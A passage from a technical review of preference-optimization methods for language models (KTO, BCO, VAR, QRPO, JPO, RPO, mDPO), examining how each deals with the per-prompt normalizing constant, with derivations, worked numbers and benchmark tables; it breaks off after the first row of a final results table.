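KTO did better than DPO even with half the data, so it can learn from unpaired answers. The reference point added about 4 points on each test, but KTO beat DPO even without it, so most of the advantage came from something else. One candidate is the shape of the loss, since replacing it with DPO's logarithmic shape lowered the score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH.

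In another test on Llama-7B, the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the good examples, leaving most bad answers without a paired good answer. KTO still outperformed DPO after they increased the weight of the remaining good examples.

The labels in these experiments make the task easier than learning from user ratings. An answer was labeled good if a judge preferred it to another answer to the same prompt, and the label still reflects that comparison after the other answer is removed from the training data. Even if both answers were excellent, one was labeled bad, so the labels did not capture differences in answer quality between prompts. Richemond and colleagues' comparison was a harder test because it labeled answers by whether they scored above the average of a batch containing many prompts.

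### BCO trains a classifier with one shift

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct argument for why good/bad labels work. Its method, BCO, treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier and trains it to separate good answers from bad ones. This training lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

Let a be the implicit reward of a good answer and b that of a bad answer to the same prompt. The classifier's loss on the two answers is

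−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log[(1 + exp(−a)) · (1 + exp(b))] = log[1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−a) + exp(b)].

The DPO loss on the pair is log[1 + exp(b − a)]. The classifier's loss has the same terms inside the logarithm plus two more, exp(−a) and exp(b), which are always positive. The classifier's loss is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it far enough must also reduce the DPO loss.

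The bound can be loose. If a is 3 and b is 1, the DPO loss is 0.127, because the answers are in the right order with a gap of 2. The classifier's loss is 1.362, because the bad answer's implicit reward is still positive. Jung and colleagues fix this by subtracting a shift δ from both rewards before classifying them. The shift cancels in a − b, so the bound still holds, and it is tightest when δ is halfway between a and b. In this example, setting δ to 2 lowers the classifier's loss to 0.627.

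With unpaired data, the halfway point for each prompt is unknown. BCO averages the implicit rewards of good answers, does the same for bad answers, and sets δ to the midpoint of the two averages, smoothed over training. At any given moment, δ is therefore the same for all prompts. The proof would allow a separate δ for each prompt, which would give a tighter bound wherever prompts differ. Because a bound doesn't determine where the two losses are lowest, the policy that minimizes the classifier's loss need not minimize the DPO loss.

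To isolate the effect of the shift, Jung and colleagues used two preference datasets in which every prompt had both a good and a bad answer. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without the shift, the classifier did worse than DPO. Adding it improved the classifier on both datasets, and the classifier then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. On one of the datasets, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, KTO achieved about half of DPO's improvement.

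#### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The bound also assumes that good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts, which is unlikely with real users. A model that writes well and programs badly will get thumbs-up ratings on essays and thumbs-down ratings on code, and a classifier can separate the two by topic alone.

BCO handles this by reweighting the bad examples. If coding prompts make up 10 percent of the good examples and 40 percent of the bad ones, each bad coding example gets a weight of one quarter. BCO estimates these ratios from the prompts, using a small text-embedding model and logistic regression. This correction varies by prompt, but it changes how much each example counts, not the constant in the reward.

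Jung and colleagues tested the reweighting by taking most good answers from one kind of task and most bad answers from another. When only a quarter of the data had prompts with both labels, KTO and BCO without reweighting made the model worse than its starting point on the task that supplied the bad answers. BCO with reweighting still improved the model on that task.

They also simulated user feedback with GPT-3.5's answers from UltraFeedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. These labels follow a fixed standard, unlike those in KTO's experiments. The plain classifier's answers beat GPT-3.5's in 12.18 percent of comparisons. Adding only the shift raised this to 13.75 percent, adding only the reweighting raised it to 14.84 percent, and adding both raised it to 16.16 percent. The gains are small, but the reweighting, which depends on the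 prompt, helped more than the single shift.

Results are worse when the labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapted models to individual users by treating each user's own writing as good and other people's writing as bad. On all five writing tasks, KTO and BCO produced text with less single-word overlap with the user's actual text than ordinary fine-tuning on that user's writing did. Ma and colleagues blame the labels, since much of what other people write is also good. A better estimate of Z would not have solved this problem. Their own method, which subtracts an estimate of the overlap between users' writing, scored higher than fine-tuning on every task.

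### A batch estimate that can cancel the reward

Z(x) is an average, so another approach is to estimate it from a sample. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, do this in a method called Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). It trains the model to imitate answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but gives each one a weight of

exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In theory, this weight is the ratio of the optimal policy's probability for the answer to the reference policy's, so training on weighted samples from the reference policy imitates the optimal policy. The weights are always positive, so the method never directly lowers an answer's probability.

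The trouble is in how VAR estimates Z. For prompt xᵢ in a batch of B examples, it uses

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) · Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ, yⱼ)/β) · π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ),

where the answers yⱼ come from all the prompts in the batch. Estimates vary by prompt, but they are not sound estimates of Z(x).

If the answers were samples from the reference policy for xᵢ, the average of exp(r/β) alone would be the right estimate. Sampling already makes likely answers appear more often, so multiplying by π_ref counts their probability twice. For prompt A in the earlier example, which has two equally likely answers, the formula gives 2.10 on average, but the true value is 4.19. With a thousand equally likely answers, the result would be too small by a factor of a thousand. Du and colleagues justify the extra factor by assuming that the answers in a large batch are spread uniformly over all possible answers. Even then, the result would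 have to be multiplied by the number of possible answers. Eight answers written for eight different prompts are also far from a uniform sample.

Mixing prompts causes a further problem. Suppose that every answer is 100 tokens long, and that the reference policy gives each token an average probability of 0.5 when the answer matches the prompt and 0.1 when it doesn't. The matching answer is then about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any other. Unless the rewards differ enormously, its term makes up almost the whole sum, and the weight becomes

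exp(r(xᵢ, yᵢ)/β) / Ẑ(xᵢ) ≈ B / π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The reward cancels, and the remaining expression gives the most weight to the answers that were least likely under the reference policy, whether or not they are good. The weight in this example would be about 10³¹, so the program behind the published results presumably rescales the probabilities. A very short answer to another prompt could also dominate the sum, and the weight would then depend on that unrelated answer's score.

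Du and colleagues report good results despite this. On a test of helpful and harmless conversation, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters earned an average reward of 57.4 after VAR and 45.7 after DPO, starting from 25.9. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal when both methods followed supervised fine-tuning (68.3 against 68.0). The same reward model scored these answers and supplied VAR's training weights, which may have favored VAR. However, VAR also did better in most comparisons that GPT-4 judged.

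A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. VAR averaged 68.4 on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, compared with 57.4 for DPO and 61.8 for the model before this training. VAR used only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and imitating good answers can improve a model however they are weighted. The comparison did not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of selecting the best answers.

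The tests of the estimator also do not settle the question. Its variance fell as the batch grew from two to eight, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Drawing eight new answers from the reference policy for each prompt produced an average score of 68.3, almost the same as the version that needs less computation.

### QRPO makes the constant known in advance

Z would be hard to estimate by sampling even with a correct formula. Matrenok and colleagues consider rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, with a beta of 0.1. Z is then the average of exp(10r), and most of it comes from answers whose rewards are about ten standard deviations above the mean. Such answers almost never appear in a sample. They calculate that a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ answers.

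Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) instead changes the reward so that Z has a known value. It replaces each answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that have an equal or lower reward. An answer that scores at least as high as 80 percent of the reference answers gets a new reward of 0.8, whatever the original scale.

The quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as long as ties are rare. A tenth of the answers fall in the top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on. This is true for every prompt. Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over these answers, so writing t for the quantile gives

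Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = [β · exp(t/β)]₀¹ = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At a beta of 1, Z is e − 1, or about 1.718. At 0.1 it is about 2,203. With the constant known, QRPO can train on one answer at a time by minimizing the average of

[q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²,

where q is the quantile. This is DRO's loss with a fixed number in place of the value network.

Training is meant to raise the probability of answers whose reward is above β log Z and lower the probability of the rest. At a beta of 1, this threshold is 0.541, or roughly the 54th percentile. At a beta of 0.1, it is 0.770, so the best answers should become ten times as likely, and an answer in the middle should fall to about 7 percent of its original probability.

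QRPO subtracts the same constant for every prompt, as BCO does at any given moment, but in QRPO this is exact because the quantile already accounts for the differences between prompts. The quantile itself is still uncertain, since developers must estimate it from a limited number of reference answers. Matrenok and colleagues show that for normally distributed rewards and a beta of 0.1 or less, estimating the quantile introduces far less noise than estimating Z.

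#### What the quantile leaves out

The quantile keeps the order of the answers to a prompt but discards the size of the differences between them. An answer slightly better than 90 percent of the reference answers gets the same reward as one much better than them. Unlike QRPO, DPO can learn such differences from enough comparisons.

QRPO also loses the difference in level between prompts. If all the answers to one prompt are excellent and all the answers to another are terrible, both sets of rewards still run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, prompt A's rewards of 2 and 0 and prompt B's rewards of 5 and 4 would both become 1 and 0.5. (The formula for Z does not apply here because there are only two possible rewards. The paper has a separate calculation for that case.) QRPO makes the constants equal, but comparing implicit rewards still does not show which of two answers to different prompts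 is better.

Developers can reshape the reward by applying a function f to the quantile, because Z can still be calculated as the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. This can give more weight to the top few percent of responses, but the same function applies to every prompt and cannot restore the original gaps between rewards.

QRPO also cannot train on a user's thumbs-up for a single answer alone, the kind of feedback that motivated these methods. To find an answer's quantile, it needs other answers to the same prompt and a reward for each, which requires a reward model or an automatic test. Although the policy trains on one answer at a time, QRPO must compare that answer with others beforehand.

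#### Results and use in released models

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, varying the starting model, the data and the settings. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor. REBEL learns from the difference between two rewards, and SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

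| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every row, with clear gains on Llama and very small ones on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the average from 20.9 to 32.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for DPO.

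The best models needed only one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training answer scored at least as well and 0 otherwise. This is a good/bad label from a comparison within one prompt, much like the labels in KTO's experiments, so fine detail in the rewards is unlikely to explain QRPO's success on Magpie-Air. More reference answers did help when the training answers came from the reference policy. When a stronger model had written the training answers, most already ranked near the top, and extra reference answers made little difference.

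At least one released family of open language models used QRPO. *Apertus* (2025) reports that QRPO and DPO gave similar results on its 8-billion-parameter model, while QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers chose a length-normalized version of QRPO, using it first with scores from a reward model and then with a language model judging answers against a set of written values.

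The main method changed for the next generation. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers used DPO to train for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, then used a form of self-distillation to align the models with the Apertus charter. Much of the DPO training was online, with the model writing 8 or 12 new answers to each prompt. Developers who can generate and score answers this way have plenty of others to compare each one with, so the case for supplying the constant is strongest for feedback that only users can give.

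## The case for comparing across prompts and images

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference data should include comparisons between answers to different prompts. It gives the example of someone reading product reviews, who may prefer a detailed review of a camera to a vague review of a film. A dataset that only compares answers to the same prompt contains no such judgments.

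Some researchers defend these comparisons by arguing that the labels are informative, at least for a separate reward model. Bansal and colleagues also change the loss so that the constants can cancel even when the prompts differ. Others apply DPO's own loss across prompts or images because they expect the model to learn something useful from the contrast.

### How annotators judge answers to different prompts

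Bansal and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts and dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each prompt had two answers, and in the ordinary comparison annotators chose between them. For the new comparison, the researchers randomly kept one answer per prompt, paired it with an answer to another prompt, and asked annotators which answer responded better to its own prompt. Annotators could also call them equal.

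GPT-3.5 made about 50,000 comparisons, and crowd workers made 2,000. The table shows how often the annotators agreed, in percent.

| Data | Prompts | Two people | People and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Same | 69 | 63 |
| Summaries | Different | 62 | 60 |
| Dialogues | Same | 70.1 | 72 |
| Dialogues | Different | 68.8 | 71 |

People agreed less often when the prompts differed, by 7 points for summaries and about 1 point for dialogues. Their average agreement across prompts was 65.4 percent, although the paper's text gives 68.

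Many of the new judgments could not have come from ordinary labels. When both answers had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators picked a winner 71 percent of the time. In one example, a user asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the model suggested dry skin and a bath. Another user asked for a chili recipe, and the model replied that it had no experience in cooking. Both answers had lost their original comparisons, but annotators preferred the dog answer because it at least addressed the question.

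Annotators also compared answers that had won earlier comparisons with answers that had lost them. The earlier loser won 19 percent of the new comparisons and tied in another 28 percent. Bansal and colleagues were surprised by this and concluded that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. The Bradley-Terry model can explain it more simply. In the earlier example, prompt B's worse answer has a reward of 4 and prompt A's better answer has a reward of 2, so the loser from B should usually beat the winner from A. Some of the reversals are probably also noise, since two people often disagree about the same pair.

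A label that compares answers to different prompts may partly reflect the prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts into three groups by quality and sampled several answers to each prompt. Both the best and the worst answers received higher rewards when the prompt was high-quality. An annotator who prefers an answer to a clear question over an answer to a muddled one may therefore be judging the questions too.

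Some comparisons hardly make sense. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer to "how to cook fried rice?" with an answer to a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi. A good answer to the cooking question is helpful, but refusing may be a good response to the wifi request. They suggest choosing pairs with similar prompts.

### Cross-prompt labels for a separate reward model

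Because a separate reward model has no normalizing constant to cancel, it can learn reward levels from labels across prompts, but better levels alone do not change the optimal policy. To improve a chatbot, cross-prompt labels must also improve the reward model's ranking within each prompt. They can do this indirectly. If answer A to one prompt beats answer B to a second prompt, and B beats answer C to the first prompt, we can infer that A beats C without comparing them.

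#### Larger gaps and more accurate labels

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, by Sun, Shen and Ton, gives another reason to expect an improvement. It assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward is larger. In its main example, the chance of a correct label is σ(a · Δ), where Δ is the gap and a is the annotator's skill. Two answers from one model to the same prompt often have similar rewards, so annotators often mislabel them. The gap is larger on average between answers to different prompts, because some prompts have better answers in general.

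For example, suppose that the rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a is 1. Annotators then label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the difference between two rewards is 4 for cross-prompt pairs, compared with 2 for same-prompt pairs, and annotators label 72.5 percent of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

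The paper proves that cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels for a wider class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions. The proof assumes that every answer has one true reward on a scale shared by all prompts, and that a reward gap of a given size is equally easy to see whether or not the prompts match. The annotation study by Bansal and colleagues casts doubt on the second assumption. More accurate labels should make annotators agree more often, but agreement fell when the prompts differed.

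A more accurate label can also be less useful. If every answer to one prompt is far better than every answer to another, annotators will get almost every comparison between them right, but the labels will be little help in finding the best answer to either prompt. In a follow-up, *Reviving The Classics*, the same three researchers (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) show that, for a simple reward model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. The information is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. They give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

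A comparison also gives more information when the two items' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model, are further apart. A good comparison is therefore between items that differ in content but have fairly similar rewards, and pairs from different prompts can meet both conditions. Shen and colleagues found that when an algorithm chose which pairs to label, allowing cross-prompt pairs made significantly better use of the labels.

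#### Tests with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels using an existing reward model instead of human annotators. The model scored the answers, and they picked each winner by a random draw based on the formula above. They then trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels, using answers from six language models. For each test prompt, each new reward model selected its highest-scoring answer out of 500, and the existing reward model scored that answer.

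Training on cross-prompt labels led to better choices than training on same-prompt labels. This is good evidence that cross-prompt labels improve comparisons among answers to the same prompt, because knowing a prompt's average reward does not help in choosing among its answers.

Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt answers were closer in quality. In one test, the researchers ranked ten answers to each prompt and compared the two in the middle. The resulting reward models were often useless, and cross-prompt pairs improved them substantially. When the researchers compared the best answer with the worst, cross-prompt pairs helped less but did no obvious harm. Two answers chosen at random had about the same average gap in quality as the two in the middle, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit.

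However, the simulated annotators could compare any two answers equally well, on a scale shared by all prompts. The experiments therefore show what happens when the theory's assumptions hold, but not that people can provide labels of this quality.

### Scoring the prompt along with the answer

To use cross-prompt labels without a separate reward model, Bansal and colleagues propose a different loss, which they call Joint Preference Optimization (JPO). It uses the probability of the prompt and the answer together:

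−log σ(β log[π_θ(x_w, y_w)/π_ref(x_w, y_w)] − β log[π_θ(x_l, y_l)/π_ref(x_l, y_l)]).

A language model can provide these probabilities because it predicts the tokens of a prompt in the same way as those of an answer.

#### Why a single constant would cancel

Imagine that the model wrote the prompt as well as the answer, and that the goal was to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two joint distributions. The derivation of DPO works as before, with the pair (x, y) in place of y:

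π_r(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all prompts and answers. Because Z is a single constant, β log Z cancels in any comparison, even between different prompts.

The joint probability is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt. The score in JPO is therefore the ordinary implicit reward plus a prompt term:

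β log[π_θ(x, y)/π_ref(x, y)] = r̂(x, y) + β log[π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)].

For the optimal model, summing π_r(x, y) over all answers to x gives π_r(x) = π_ref(x) · Z(x)/Z. The prompt term is then β log Z(x) − β log Z, where β log Z(x) is the per-prompt constant missing from DPO and β log Z is the same for every prompt.

In the earlier example with beta at 1, Z(x) was 4.19 for prompt A and 101.5 for prompt B. If the reference model writes each prompt half the time, Z is their average, about 52.9, and the prompt terms are −2.53 for A and 0.65 for B. Adding them changes the implicit rewards of the two better answers from 0.57 and 0.38 to −1.97 and 1.03. B's answer now scores 3 higher than A's, which matches the difference in their true rewards.

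#### What the prompt term does to the model

As a side effect of the correction, the optimal model in this example would write prompt B 96 percent of the time and prompt A 4 percent. These probabilities are no use in a chatbot, where users write the prompts.

The prompt term could also weaken the training signal. If a label favors an answer to prompt B over an answer to prompt A, the model can lower the loss by making B's text more probable and A's text less probable, without improving its answers to either. A Reddit post is usually much longer than its summary, so the prompt term could account for much of the change in the score. The same parameters determine the probabilities of prompts and answers, so the effect on the answers is hard to predict.

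Bansal and colleagues propose their loss directly rather than deriving it from a reward problem in this way, and they describe the prompt term as a correction factor. Their appendix proves only that JPO reduces to DPO when the two prompts are the same, because the prompt terms then cancel.

#### Results against DPO and KTO

The researchers trained Mistral-7B with each method. GPT-3.5, which had also labeled the training data, then judged the model's answers on 500 test prompts against the reference answers in the dataset. The table gives average win rates in percent.

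| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO had an advantage in these tests because it trained on both kinds of comparison, which gave it about twice as many labels as DPO. A fairer test on summaries kept the number of labels the same and made half of them cross-prompt. JPO then won 71.9 percent of the time, 4.2 points more than DPO but only half a point more than KTO. Training on cross-prompt labels alone gave a win rate of 71.7 percent, so these labels can replace same-prompt labels on this task. None of the experiments removed the prompt term, so its contribution is unknown.

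JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, but we can learn little from this result about the value of cross-prompt labels because the researchers did not collect any for this test. They matched preferred answers in UltraFeedback with rejected answers to other prompts and assumed that the preferred answers would win. In their annotation study, preferred answers won only about half of such comparisons, so any improvement from these pairs came without reliable labels.

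### Weighting pairs by the similarity of their prompts

*Relative Preference Optimization* (RPO; Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also creates pairs without collecting new labels. It compares every preferred answer in a batch with every rejected answer, including those to other prompts. Eight ordinary pairs give 64 comparisons, of which DPO would use only eight.

RPO compares answers across prompts because a bad answer to one question can be instructive for a related one. For example, a poor answer to why sunlight matters for plant growth is probably also a poor explanation of photosynthesis. This doesn't work for unrelated questions, so RPO gives more weight to pairs with similar prompts.

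A small embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and d is the cosine distance between two vectors, which is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Each pair starts with a weight of exp(−d/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to one for each preferred answer. With ω for the final weight, the loss on a pair is

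−log σ(ω · [r̂(x_i, y_w) − r̂(x_j, y_l)]).

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the difference between the two normalizing constants. They argue that similar prompts have similar constants, and that the low weight on other pairs makes the difference unimportant. But the weight multiplies the whole comparison, so it reduces a pair's influence without shrinking the missing term relative to the implicit rewards. The paper lists the assumption of a constant Z(x) as a limitation and suggests that a neural network could estimate Z(x), much as DRO does.

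Unrelated prompts can also get a large share of the weight. With τ at 0.5, an unrelated prompt starts with a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135, compared with 1 for the same prompt. In a batch of eight unrelated prompts, each preferred answer would get about 51 percent of its weight from its own rejected answer and the other 49 percent from the seven other rejected answers, about 7 percent each.

#### Which weights worked

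Yin and colleagues compared several ways of setting the weights on Mistral-7B, using Anthropic's dialogues and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Weights | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.26 |
| RPO, equal weights | 68.36 |
| RPO, 80 percent on the same-prompt pair and the rest shared equally | 69.92 |
| RPO, weighted by similarity | 78.52 |

Adding comparisons with other prompts helped only when they were weighted by similarity. This is a little puzzling, because closely related prompts should be rare in a random batch of eight drawn from 170,000 dialogues. Each win rate comes from only 256 prompts, so the best version's lead over DPO amounts to 16 answers. RPO's win rate did rise with the number of pairs per GPU, from 71.48 percent with two to 78.52 percent with eight, as we would expect if larger batches contain more useful contrasts.

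RPO's advantage could also come partly from a lower effective beta. The weight is inside the logistic function, so it has the same effect as lowering beta for that pair. In the example above, a weight of 0.51 would cut beta roughly in half for same-prompt pairs. DPO's win rate rose from 58.59 to 72.26 percent when the researchers lowered beta from 0.8 to 0.1, and they did not test DPO with values below 0.1.

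The researchers also tested an unpaired version, in which they separated the preferred and rejected answers and shuffled them. The table gives win rates in percent for the main comparisons.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, dialogue | Llama 2 13B, dialogue | Mistral 7B, dialogue | Mistral 7B, summaries | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
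| RPO, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
| RPO, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

Paired RPO beat DPO in every column, though only slightly on summaries. It led KTO by only about one point on the two Llama models. Changing the embedding model or τ shifted the smaller Llama model's result by up to 3.5 points, but every setting still beat DPO. The unpaired version beat DPO in four columns and lost in one, which suggests that contrasts between prompts can often make up for the missing second response to a prompt.

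### Contrasting two images

The case for a direct contrast is stronger with images because the answer stays the same while the image changes. Wang and colleagues designed mDPO after an experiment in which they trained Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, using DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. They then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on a test of questions about images. The model had apparently learned which answers sounded better without learning to check them against the image.

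mDPO therefore adds the swapped-image loss described earlier. As a comparison of rewards, it leaves out the difference between the two normalizing constants. But we can also rearrange its margin, with m for the original image and m′ for the damaged one, as

β log[π_θ(y|m, x)/π_θ(y|m′, x)] − β log[π_ref(y|m, x)/π_ref(y|m′, x)].

The first term measures how much more probable the answer is with the original image than with the damaged one, and the second measures the same thing for the reference policy. The loss falls when the answer depends more on the image than it did before training. Increasing this dependence is a sensible goal for a model that makes too little use of images, and it does not require the implicit rewards to be comparable.

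By default, mDPO makes the damaged image by taking a random crop of less than 20 percent of the original. In the paper's tests, this worked better than using an unrelated image, which the paper considers too easy to tell apart from the original. As in RPO, the most useful contrast came from a similar context. However, a crop can still show everything the answer mentions, and the loss then trains the model to give a correct answer a lower probability.

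#### Why mDPO needs an anchor

The model can also widen the contrast in an unhelpful way. If the implicit reward of the answer is 2 with the original image and 0 with the crop, the margin is 2. The margin is also 2 if the implicit rewards are 0 and −2, but then the model has become less likely to give the answer with the crop and no more likely to give it with the original.

mDPO includes an anchor loss to favor the first outcome, and SymMPO later adopted it. In this example, the loss is 0.127 for the first outcome and 0.693 for the second.

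The full objective adds the DPO, image and anchor losses with equal weights. Training with it produced fewer hallucinations than DPO on most measures, and removing the image loss hurt results more than removing the anchor. Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that pushed down the implicit rewards of the rejected answer and of the preferred answer under the damaged image, but saw no clear improvement. They suggest that the same kind of contrast could help whenever a model underuses part of its input, such as a document supplied with a question.

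## Whether omitting the constant changes what a model learns

mDPO's image-swap loss leaves out c, the difference between the two images' normalizing constants, and mDPO still reduced hallucinations. Perhaps c matters little, or perhaps contrasting images helps so much that it outweighs the harm. The algebra limits what kind of harm we should expect, but the experiments so far can't tell these explanations apart.

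### A fixed offset changes the weights

Suppose first that c is a fixed number for each pair. With u for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the gradient of the corrected loss is

−σ(−(u + c)) · ∇u.

For a single pair, omitting c therefore changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. When u is 0.5, the weight is 0.378 if c is 0, 0.076 if c is 2, and 0.818 if c is −2.

Omitting the constant can still change the direction of a whole update, because an update sums the gradients of many pairs. At the start of training, the image-swap loss weights all pairs equally. If c is 2 for one pair and −2 for another, the corrected loss gives the second pair 7.4 times the weight of the first. This hardly matters if both pairs train the same skill, but if one trains reading signs and the other counting objects, omitting the constant changes the mix of skills the model learns.

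The offset also affects how far training pushes each pair. The weight falls to 0.05 when u + c reaches 2.94, so u must reach 2.94 without an offset but only 0.94 if c is 2. With beta at 0.1, as in the main experiments on mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO, the difference of 2 is a factor of about 500 million in relative probability, or 1.22 per token over a 100-token answer.

An offset that was the same for every pair would do little harm. SimPO deliberately subtracts a fixed number from each margin, as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) describes, and developers tune that number like any other setting. The strict side must therefore be worried that c varies between pairs.

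### An offset that depends on the policy

If c changes with the model's parameters, the gradient becomes

−σ(−(u + c)) · (∇u + ∇c).

Omitting c now also removes ∇c, so even the gradient of a single pair can point in the wrong direction. Liu et al. and Deng et al. disagree about whether this can happen. The answer depends on what determines the level of the reward.

Instead of a fixed reward behind the labels, which makes c a constant, we could take the reward to be one for which the current policy is optimal. Many rewards fit that description, and we need a convention to choose among them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, use one such convention in a method that compares single tokens from a preferred and a rejected answer. The two tokens follow different text, so each has its own context and the constants do not cancel. In one version of the method, the score of a token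 averages zero over the reference policy's choices in each context. Applied to whole answers, this convention gives

β log Z(m, x) = β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), with both policies conditioned on m and x.

This divergence grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so c does depend on the policy.

The earlier example of the dog and the ball, where u was −0.566, shows how much the convention matters.

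| What fixes the reward level | c | u + c |
|---|---|---|
| The true rewards | 2.566 | 2 |
| The reference policy's average reward is zero for each image | −0.434 | −1 |
| The normalizing constant is 1 for each image | 0 | −0.566 |

All three rows belong to the same optimal policy. Only the true rewards favor the photograph.

### What the label means

The last row contains the best defense of comparing implicit rewards across images. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the implicit reward is the member of its class whose constant is 1. Im and colleagues add that a language model's output probabilities always sum to one, so the constant stays at 1 throughout training. If the label is about the implicit reward itself, then c is zero and the image-swap loss omits nothing. Minimizing that loss means raising the answer's probability, relative to the reference policy, by a larger factor with one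 image than with the other.

The dispute is then about what the label means. Suppose people see an answer with two images and say which image it fits better. They are judging the answer without knowing how much its probability has changed since the start of training, so their labels are about the true reward, and c belongs in the loss. But when a developer crops an image and declares the original the winner without anyone judging the two, the label specifies what the developer wants training to do, which can be to produce a larger relative rise in likelihood.

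*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) mixes the two meanings. It derives its image loss from comparisons that people make, but the training pairs come from blurring, pixelating or editing images and treating the undamaged version as preferred. It also keeps c in the derivation and then removes it with an inequality. Write f(z) for −log σ(z), which is a convex function. Then

f(u + c) ≤ ½ f(2u) + ½ f(2c).

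If c does not depend on the policy, training can lower an upper bound on the corrected loss by lowering only the first term. The inequality is correct, but training on this bound does not restore the right weights. The weight is σ(−2u) whatever the value of c, so it is 0.269 when u is 0.5. If people labeled the dog example many times, the bound would be lowest at u = 1, far from the correct value of −0.566.

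The reply from normalized rewards is sound, but it gives up DPO's guarantee. With enough comparisons, DPO's derivation leads to the policy that best trades reward against divergence from the reference. A label that only describes a desired change in probability leads to no particular policy. If the original image always wins, u has no best value, and the learning rate and the length of training decide where it ends up. (Ordinary DPO behaves the same way on a dataset with one label per pair, but there more labels would solve the problem.)

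A relative rise in probability is also an odd goal for answers that are already likely. If the reference policy gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, training can multiply that probability by at most 1.11, so most of the increase in u must come from making the answer less likely with the damaged image. This mainly affects short answers such as "yes", since long answers start out much less likely.

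### DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same images

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, with each of the three methods, using the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs and the same training settings. The AMBER benchmark contains questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. Object-HalBench measures how often the model's descriptions mention objects that are not in the image. In MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 checks answers about 96 images for hallucinations. The table gives percentages.

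| Method | AMBER accuracy | Object-HalBench, responses with hallucinations | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 71.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
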